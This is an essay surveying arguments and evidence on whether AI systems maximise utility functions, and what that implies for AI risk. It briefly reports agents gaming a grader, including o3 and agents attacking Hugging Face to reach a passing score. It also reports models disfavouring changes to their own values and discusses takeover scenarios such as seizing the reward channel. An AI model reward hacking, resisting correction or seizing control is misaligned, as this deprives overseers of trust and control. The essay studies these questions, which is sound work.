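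Defenders point out that the extra assumptions are often easy to make. Even a bacterium has to use limited resources efficiently, so a coherence theorem may help us understand how it searches for food. Shah objects to the abstract argument, but he agrees that we can apply the theorems to a system whose resources we can identify.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. This test would exclude the twitching creature, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it as well as one that models the whole world and works out which twitch gets a 1, and is far shorter. A chess program would pass, because asking which move would help it win is much quicker than working through its code by hand. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their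 maze agents do well on a similar test, since they predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

Shah responds that the test also applies to harmless systems. For many people without technical training, the best way to predict a laptop is to suppose that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't fear that it will take over the world. One answer is that a system is more dangerous when our best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser, so mice can have goals without being a threat. The test is also hard to use in practice, because to apply it to a proposed AI we would already need to know a good deal about how the AI would behave.

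In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, one defender argued that training supplies what the coherence argument lacks. A reinforcement learning environment that grades results gives low scores to strategies that go back and forth without making progress, so training should remove a desire for pointless trades. This is a reasonable argument for expecting AI systems to care about outcomes, and it fits the behavior of agents that worked for days towards a passing score. But it depends on how developers train their systems, whereas the coherence argument was supposed to defend the opening step without relying on training.

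### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), finds a more basic flaw. The argument requires a theorem stating that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He examines the theorems people cite and finds that none states this.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What it does not establish |
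|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Expected utility can represent preferences that satisfy certain axioms | That breaking the axioms leads to losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability make an agent accept bets that guarantee a loss | Anything about its preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Anything about preferences or losses |
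| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | Anything about agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive |

Yudkowsky gives an example of a Dutch book. Somebody who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will swap an apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. They lose 0.2 apples either way, but they accept because they calculate the expected value as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. The example shows a fault in the person's beliefs, but not whether they can rank apples against everything else they want.

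Arbital's *Coherence theorems* makes a related distinction between theorems that attach a penalty to incoherence and theorems that map decisions or beliefs that already have certain properties onto a mathematical structure. To get from penalties to expected utility, someone has to show that violating each axiom carries a penalty, and Thornley thinks nobody has shown this for the completeness axiom.

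If preferring something just means choosing it, every agent seems to satisfy completeness. Thornley replies that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. It can be indifferent, as it might be between two pots of $10, and then adding a dollar to either pot will make it prefer that one. Or it can have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. For example, it may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. A utility function can't represent this gap, because u(album) would have to equal both u(egg) and u(egg + $1), but u(egg + $1) must be higher than u(egg) since the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

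Without a further rule, such an agent could be exploited. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and lose the dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, the agent then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

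The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which it likes less than X, and Z, which it likes less than Y. The rule forbids Y, and taking Z instead would go against the agent's preferences. But because those preferences are transitive, the agent also likes Z less than X, so it would have taken X if it had foreseen these options.

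A simpler rule doesn't work as well. John Wentworth had suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Suppose the agent holds the egg. A trader offers the album for it, and would then offer the egg plus a dollar for the album. Under Wentworth's rule the agent refuses the first trade, so it misses the chance to gain a dollar and still have the egg.

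The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps for all four axioms in a 2022 book. One is designed to force an agent with gaps in its preferences to lose. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead, not on those already turned down. Thornley points out that a forecast about AI would instead have to assume that advanced agents will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. They have a good reason not to, because Thornley's rule protects them. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't show what happens to agents with gaps.

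Weaker theorems are easy to prove. Take a finite set of options and an agent that pays only to move to something it strictly prefers. A trader can charge it for a series of trades that ends where it began if and only if its strict preferences contain a cycle. If they contain none, we can number the options so that each has a higher number than those the agent likes less. We give 1 to an option that the agent doesn't prefer to any other, set it aside, give 2 to such an option among the rest, and so on. But when the agent has no preference between two options, the numbers may rank either one higher, and we can't use them to predict how the agent will choose between gambles. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of essays on the subject, also lists *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* by Wentworth and David Lorell.

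### Does a rule amount to a ranking?

Some readers objected to Thornley's title because the theorems he discusses are real and relevant to coherence. One of them also found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another reader suggested an AI for which a full ranking would take too much computation, one that copies the gaps in human values, and one that takes a default action whenever a situation is unlike its training.

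Charlie Steiner replies that once an agent following the rule has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it will always refuse the egg alone. After enough decisions like this, its choices may look from outside as though they came from a complete ranking. Another commenter, Lucius, adds that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so it doesn't matter whether an agent had its ranking from the start or makes it up as it goes along.

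Thornley answers that people making coherence arguments can't ignore what an agent's preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money and has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. We have to specify what it cares about to predict what it will do, and once we have, we can also observe gaps in its preferences from outside. Shah's objection also depended on what counts as an outcome.

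Steiner's point seems right about an agent that has already made most of the choices it will ever make. It is less useful for predicting what a new agent will do, because the ranking that emerges depends on the order of the offers. Another commenter notes that the rule requires memory, and that a sheep can't turn down the option of being eaten by a clever wolf. The need for memory is a real drawback, but the wolf is a weaker objection because it would be just as dangerous to a sheep with complete preferences.

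### Pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees with Shah that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but she thinks coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. An agent may notice that it is wasting things it wants and change its preferences, its makers may change them, or agents with more coherent preferences may outcompete it. She therefore treats coherence as a pressure on agents rather than something a theorem guarantees.

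Whether the pressure applies depends on what the agent actually wants, even if its behaviour looks coherent from outside. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a worse membership than the original. We could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, perhaps one that rewards the program for agreeing to things. But if the program wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, it has a reason to change.

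She expects such changes will usually make an agent more goal-directed. If it has been indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball, it is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of 12 than to develop a desire for an elaborate sequence of trades. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world, just as a car gets further if its two drivers stop taking turns driving toward different places.

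It is unclear how strong this pressure would be. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, expect a loss large enough to matter, treat that loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent with circular preferences might instead conclude that losing the money was good, because each trade was good. It might also find an easier solution, such as refusing any trade that completes a circle, and leave its preferences as they are. Grace points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

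In the discussion of Grace's essay, Ngo replied that the main thing missing is an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. If preferences are just patterns in behaviour, Shah's objection applies again. If they are something inside the agent, nobody has said what, and Grace tentatively defines them by the actions they tend to produce. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a video game, who dies when they reach zero. Health points have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but they wouldn't help anyone understand a liver. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that proving doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that they could be useful for that, but not for designing an artificial liver, and he thinks people who use utilities to reason about AI design make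 a similar mistake.

Shah and Grace turned out to disagree less than their essays suggest. Shah accepts that coherence may make a weakly goal-directed system strongly goal-directed, though he doesn't know how large the effect is. But he doubts that an intelligent system must have goals at all. He finds it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system (traditionally, a program that answers questions by applying stored rules) would not care about anything, in which case the pressure Grace describes would have no goals to strengthen.

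## Measuring whether language models have utility functions

Even if no theorem proves that a competent system must act as if it had a utility function, researchers can check whether a particular system does. Brown and Young tested maze agents by fitting scores to some of the agents' choices and using those scores to predict the rest. With a language model, the options can be anything a sentence can describe.

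### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented a model with two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They tested 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order.

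Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so a program picked which ones to ask about. It favoured outcomes that seemed close in value and that it had not yet compared often.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers fitted a *Thurstonian* model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

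P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the means of two outcomes differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5. The square root is 0.71, the ratio is 1.41, and the model should choose the better outcome 92% of the time. If the standard deviation of one outcome were 2 instead, the figure would drop to 69%. Adding a constant to every mean leaves these probabilities alone, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function allows the same changes.

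The fit improved with model size. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and made circular choices less often. Across sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models made circular choices less than 1% of the time. Random choices would be circular 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity it produced. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The information is therefore present in the network, but a probe cannot establish that the network uses it to choose. The network might well represent how good or bad an asteroid impact is just as part of understanding English.

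They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but they do not identify these with the training objective. They write that reward models represent a kind of utility for guiding text, but that this should not be confused with the language model's own values, just as ordinary fine-tuning does not define the model's personal preferences. So some of the strongest advocates of the view that language models have utility functions also reject equating utility with reward.

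### Gambles, means and open questions

Like a reward model's scores, the Thurstonian numbers reflect how reliably a model chooses one option over another, but they don't show what risks it would take. Mazeika and colleagues therefore included gambles among the options. In a made-up example, receiving $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a fitted utility of −1. An even chance of each should then have a utility of 0. If the utility fitted to the model's choices is 0.3 instead, the error is 0.3.

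Across the models, this error shrank with scale, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. This is a demanding test, because nothing in the fitting procedure makes the two scales agree. But some error remained, so the result shows a trend across models and does not establish that any of them passes the test.

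The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad ending 0, a starting point that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 0.7, and one that leads to it 20% of the time should be worth 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely.

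The last test replaced the forced choice with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The researchers checked whether the model named the painting with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but on a large minority of questions the model named something it had supposedly ranked lower. The test also still measured only the models' answers to questions about preferences.

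Some of the rankings were disturbing. To compare numbers of lives, the researchers fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people saved and a and b depend on who they are. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These ratios are sensitive to small differences in the fit. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b means a ratio of ten to one, since e^2.3 is about 10. If a is 2, the same difference means only about three to one.

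Two other findings bear on the drives Omohundro predicted. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. But they were also more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues say the first result does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### What a forced choice hides

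Allowing a model to reply only "A" or "B" is a poor test of the completeness axiom, because the model can hardly violate the axiom in that format. How a model responds when it has no preference therefore matters a good deal.

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern with "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering with the same letter as a way of expressing indifference, and they count it as choosing each option half the time. This made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices.

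The interpretation is reasonable, but the answers could also express what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Offering a slightly larger sum would distinguish the two, as adding a dollar did with the Fabergé egg. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, no single utility for the car could represent its attitude. The paper's three amounts are too far apart to settle this, and the Thurstonian model would represent a gap as a larger standard deviation anyway.

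Giving models an explicit "Indifferent" option creates its own problems. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered this option and printed some of the models' written reasoning. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, a version of the open model Qwen3 wrote that an AI has no personal preferences and cannot receive money. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30. That answer fits a utility function in which more money is better, but the model's reasoning was mostly about what the user expected.

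A more familiar worry is that the results depend on wording. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their survey on two models in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, so the ranking is not an accident of one prompt. But the list includes both kayaks and asteroids, so the correlation could be strong even if many outcomes of similar value changed order.

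Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found this kind of instability when models chose between investments. Moving an option within the menu could change the value a model assigned to it, and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the others. The order of preference stayed fairly stable while its strength varied, so the instability affected the choice only when two options were close in value.

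It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. Some of the questions make more sense if the model answers as a character who could do things a language model can't, such as paddle a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues told one model to answer as various American politicians. The correlation between the resulting utilities was 0.98 for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. One network can thus produce very different utility functions, each of which may be coherent. The function fitted to an assistant's ordinary answers can therefore be attributed to the assistant character at least as naturally as to the network.

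### Testing the axioms

Instead of fitting a function, researchers can test von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms directly. Tak and colleagues wrote a test for each:

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, and counted it as a failure if the model changed its choice or refused to compare.
- For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three, for instance telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that results in a death.
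- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- For independence, they mixed the same third option into both sides of a choice and checked that the preference stayed the same.

Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned in writing before answering met these basic requirements more often than models that answered immediately, which often failed them. This is fairly good evidence that reasoning makes choices more consistent. However, the prompts for continuity and independence stated that the model's goal was to maximise its monetary gain. Passing those two tests therefore shows that a model can compare expected amounts of money when asked to, but not that it has stable preferences of its own.

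In another of their experiments, which included no such instruction, Qwen3 with reasoning enabled chose between a certain sum and a gamble. It switched sharply from one to the other where their expected values were equal. A model that follows this rule takes a 30% chance of $38, worth $11.40 on average, over a certain $10, but turns down a 30% chance of $28, worth $8.40. Qwen3's utility for money was close to linear. When prompted to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, and when prompted to feel angry, it gambled even at an expected loss.

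Buchanan and Foster studied the opposite condition, in which a model must choose with a single token, with no room to reason. Their twelve models chose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve were risk averse, though the degree varied between companies. Since the tasks and models also differed, we can't safely conclude that reasoning turns a risk-averse model into a risk-neutral one. But both results make it hard to speak of *the* utility function of a language model without saying how it was prompted.

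Their paper also proves a neat but easily misread result. A language model gives each possible token a raw score uᵢ and chooses it with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Economists use the same formula for a person who maximises utility plus random noise. If the scores for "A" and "B" are 2 and 1, and no other token has any real chance, the model picks "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. An observer can therefore read the utilities directly from the network's last layer. But every model of this design has such scores, including one that always favours whichever option comes first. Buchanan and Foster accordingly treat the axioms as restrictions to test. Their models were at or near a perfect score on transitivity, continuity and preferring a higher return at the same risk, and did worst on ignoring position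 and irrelevant options.

Economists have a further test for choices with a budget. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys five oranges when oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1. The next day the prices are reversed and the shopper buys five apples. On each day, the basket bought on the other day would have cost only $5, so each basket seems better than the other, and no utility function that values both fruits fits. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index measures how far the budgets must shrink before such contradictions disappear. This shopper scores 0.5 and a perfectly consistent one scores 1. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budget choices involving risk, time, gifts and food, and was more consistent than people in comparable experiments. He adds that those tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. He also reviews an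 experiment in which telling models to act as specialists, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made them substantially less consistent.

Andrews cites 2025 work in which Chadwick and colleagues exploited models, using money pumps against those with circular preferences and Dutch books against those with inconsistent probabilities. He also gives a way to measure how inconsistent probabilities are, by the largest loss an opponent can guarantee per unit staked. This is 0.15 for someone who gives heads 60% and tails 70%. An agent that maximises expected utility needs coherent probabilities as well as coherent preferences, and reasoning has helped less with probabilities. On one benchmark of logically related forecasts, even models that reasoned at length were substantially inconsistent.

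### Do the preferences move anything?

If a model really prefers one outcome to another, it should be willing to do something to bring the preferred outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the forced-choice survey with four kinds of outcome: policies, and saved lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

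They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, framing each task as a competition. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was selected as the best. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts by majority vote, without seeing the promises.

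The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The same judges readily detected other influences.

| What the prompts compared | How often the first won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
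| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. Among other changes to the texts, it made essays 17 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 words.

A null result is persuasive only if the experiment could have found an effect. This one could have detected an effect nearly as large as that of a plea for effort, and the interval excludes an average benefit of more than about four percentage points. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models were not already doing their best, because the prompt with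 the preferred outcome won only 48.6% of the time against the prompt that the plea for effort had easily beaten.

The experiment cannot rule out that the models cared about the outcomes but didn't believe the sponsor was real. Suppose (the figures are invented) that trying harder would raise a model's chance of winning from 10% to 15%, and that the model gives the sponsor a 1% chance of being real. Trying harder then raises the chance of the outcome by 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. An expected utility maximiser with almost any competing concern might ignore so small a gain. The result for harmful outcomes counts somewhat against this explanation, because the models did respond to a fictional sponsor when the cause was bad. But training against harmful requests could produce that response whether or not a model believes the story.

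A preference might also guide choices without affecting effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An agent that chose whom to help based on such preferences could do harm even if it wrote no better essays for the causes it favoured. The seven models also did not include the latest frontier systems, which cost too much to test.

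By contrast, the late version of o3 broke its promises far more often when it had learned that its grader rewarded completing the task by any means. If both results hold up, a language model's answers about kayaks and foreign lives may be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour, and its training history, which none of these surveys cover, may be a better one.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

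Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question from the other side, by examining how models fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way every time. One with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. They therefore ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

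Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the incoherent share. Differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, as expected from statistics.

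Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there consistently.

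Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is likelier to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That conclusion depends heavily on what their measure captures. In the programming tasks, the error is the squared difference between a pass and the actual result. If an agent passes a test with probability p, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore p. An agent that passes a test 10% of the time has an incoherence of 10%, and a better agent that passes 50% of the time has an incoherence of 50%. So incoherence can rise because a model has stopped failing consistently and started to succeed. This doesn't account for the finding about longer attempts, which had similar scores, but it is a reason to be cautious when comparing weaker and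 stronger models.

A wrong answer to a physics question is not much like the pursuit of a goal. The researchers needed tasks with known right answers, because bias is defined only relative to a target. They believe the objectives of these tasks had no serious flaw, and they expect that bias from a badly specified training objective would come to dominate as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept working towards a passing score for days, which shows that long sequences of action do not always become incoherent.

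*Utility Engineering* found that larger models are more coherent, while *The Hot Mess of AI* found that this depends on the task. The findings do not contradict each other, because *Utility Engineering* measures whether single-letter answers fit a ranking and *The Hot Mess of AI* measures whether long attempts end in the same place. A person can likewise have firm preferences but carry out complicated plans unreliably.

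### What a good fit establishes

Andrews points out that, by theorems linking axioms to utility functions, a model's answers to a finite set of questions satisfy the right axioms if and only if some utility function fits them. If one does, no further test of the same answers can reject it. But many other functions usually fit too, and they can differ on every option that the questions left out. The function that fits best may also be a terrible one to act on.

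Mazeika and colleagues, and Zhou and Ackerman, fitted functions that also predicted answers left out of the fitting, so "the model prefers A to B" is a useful summary of how the model will answer. But the model could still be answering without using a ranking, as the umbrella program did when it followed a fixed rule.

One way to test whether a model's answers come from a single ranking is to change the ranking and see what else changes. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to give the forced-choice answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, it named its highest-ranked outcome 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% after. They take this as a sign that the model continued to use its utilities, and it is some evidence that one ranking lies behind both kinds of answer. But both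 before and after retraining, the model named something other than its highest-ranked outcome in more than six out of ten open questions.

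## Which catastrophe arguments survive without the utility function

A model's answers can fit a ranking of outcomes without the model acting on that ranking. Surveys of models' preferences therefore do not establish the first premise of the argument for catastrophe, that a powerful AI will maximise some utility function. Critics conclude that the argument fails for the systems companies build today. Some also conclude that those systems are not dangerous, which is much harder to defend.

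### The critics' case

The objectives that companies use to train language models rank predictions, answers or attempts at a task. None of them measures how good it would be for the system to keep running or to control more resources. Many AI systems are also not agents. A translation program, for example, produces its output and stops. For such systems, an argument that starts from "the AI maximises its utility function" has a false premise.

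In a 2025 forum exchange about how to explain AI risk to the public, one writer claimed that current utility functions do not optimise towards values that treat humans as morally valuable. When challenged, the writer agreed that current systems have no utility functions in the strict sense and said they had used the term loosely for losses and reward signals. They maintained that the concern still applies, because optimising towards badly chosen goals can do more harm as systems become more general. Their critic replied that readers who know what a utility function is will see a false claim, and that the argument needs to be valid before anyone works on its presentation.

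The repaired claim still conflates the objective a system was trained on with a goal the system pursues. A system has a reason to resist shutdown only if it itself pursues a goal.

Grace argues that no physical system, present or future, can maximise utility exactly, because doing so takes too much computation. Every real goal-directed thing, from a thermostat to a person, is therefore at most a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a robot that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would not look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and it would rebuild itself as a better maximiser only if its reflexes happened to lead it to do so.

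Grace also doubts that customers will always pay for systems closer to maximisers. Goal-directed systems are useful because a user can set an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. But if maximisers do damage whenever the objective is slightly wrong, buyers will want systems that are less goal-directed, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She still expects more agency than would be best for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the buyers.

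### From "no utility function" to "no danger"

Suppose somebody argues that a bridge will collapse because it is made of paper. If it is actually made of wood, the argument fails, but the bridge may still collapse.

A system can be dangerous without exactly maximising a utility function, as humans show. Grace counts humans as pseudo-agents and thinks they are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. An AI could have every human bias, or break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in rare and unimportant cases. It could work on its goal for one second in five and spend the other four trying not to be switched off. No simple utility function over outcomes would fit such a system exactly, but anyone trying to switch it off would have much the same problem as with a maximiser.

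The critics' objections remove the general argument that almost any goal would make a system dangerous. Without it, someone has to explain how a particular kind of system would come to do harm. At least four such explanations exist, and they rely on different premises.

### A system that pursues its training objective

The explanation closest to the original argument is that the AI pursues the objective its developers trained it on. This requires that the objective rank outcomes in the world, and that the system represent the objective and act on it in situations that training did not cover. AlphaZero uses its objective to plan, but only in board games. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but ran past it, so a reward does not automatically become a goal. The best evidence for this explanation is that the late version of o3 changed its behaviour to suit what it had learned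 about its grader.

Even if a system pursues its objective, the danger depends on what the objective is. Grace mentions an AI that aims only to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a while, then gather enough influence to raise revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that an AI that pursued the reward signal itself might seize control of the channel that delivers it.

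A better objective would help with the revenue maximiser, because the maximiser pursues what the objective describes. It would do little about an AI that pursues the signal itself, since such an AI could obtain the signal without doing what the objective describes. Developers would instead have to keep the signal out of the AI's reach.

### Goals that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give a superhuman AI goals that nobody chose, and that the AI will kill everyone in pursuing them. Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*.

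The argument that training could give an AI dangerous unintended goals does not require the training objective to be anyone's utility function. A mismatch between the objective and the AI's goals is part of the problem it describes. The argument does require the AI to have lasting goals about the world that conflict badly with human interests. CoinRun and the maze with keys show that training can produce an AI that competently pursues an unintended goal, though in these cases the goal concerned a small video game.

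Amber Dawn (2023), in *Where I'm at with AI risk*, doubts that such examples support arguments for catastrophe, because the unintended behaviour usually resembles the intended behaviour. A program trained on a virtual boat race learned to go round in circles crashing into targets, which is not wildly different from racing around a course. She also expects an AI trained on vast amounts of human data to learn goals with human-like limits, such as not murdering anyone.

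Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies in the comments that how much two sets of goals overlap is a separate question from how bad the goals that don't overlap are. He adds that training an AI on facts about humans is no more reason to expect human-like goals than training it on facts about clouds is to expect it to act like a cloud. This comparison seems too quick for language models, because pretraining makes them imitate human writing as well as learn facts about humans. But a network that can imitate a kind person can also imitate a cruel one, so imitation alone doesn't settle which limits the finished system will have.

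Bensinger's point about testing is stronger. Developers cannot penalise an AI for killing everyone, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty. They have to train the AI where it can't do serious harm and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where it can. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, explains that an AI following the rule "never kill anyone" would do no better in training than one following "don't kill anyone during training". Keerthana Gopalakrishnan suggests that developers can release systems in stages and test how they generalise to increasingly hard situations. This would catch many failures, but it works less well if a model can detect when it is being tested.

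Grunewald's two rules show that different goals can fit the same training data, but not how likely training is to produce each one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so the rules that fit are not all equally probable. "Never kill anyone" is the simpler of the two, which is mildly reassuring. But "go right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin", and the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

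Grace questions whether any difference between an AI's values and ours would lead to catastrophe. Humans also differ from one another, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than having other humans in charge. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, since leaving out a single component such as boredom might produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that leaving out the nose would also ruin a face, but image generators almost never make that mistake. Her analogy works best for typical cases, because an image generator only has to produce ordinary faces, while an AI that pursues a goal hard may look for extreme cases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the learned reward models they tested became misleading under strong selection for high scores.

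The goals must also be long-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend time gathering resources to get better at chess. Grace notes that humans often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may be little demand for AI that plans a century ahead.

Finally, the AI has to be able to defeat people who resist it. Grace thinks that arguments for catastrophe overrate individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the oceans because they live in a society with accumulated knowledge and trade. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human would therefore not automatically outdo human society, especially if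 its owners kept its earnings. Grace concedes that AI systems may be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so the argument is stronger against a sudden takeover by a few systems than against a gradual one by many.

### Theorems about power

Some researchers have tried to show that keeping options open helps with most goals, so that we needn't know which goal an AI has. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. They leave the reward function open and ask what the best policy would do as the rewards vary. They define the power of a state s as

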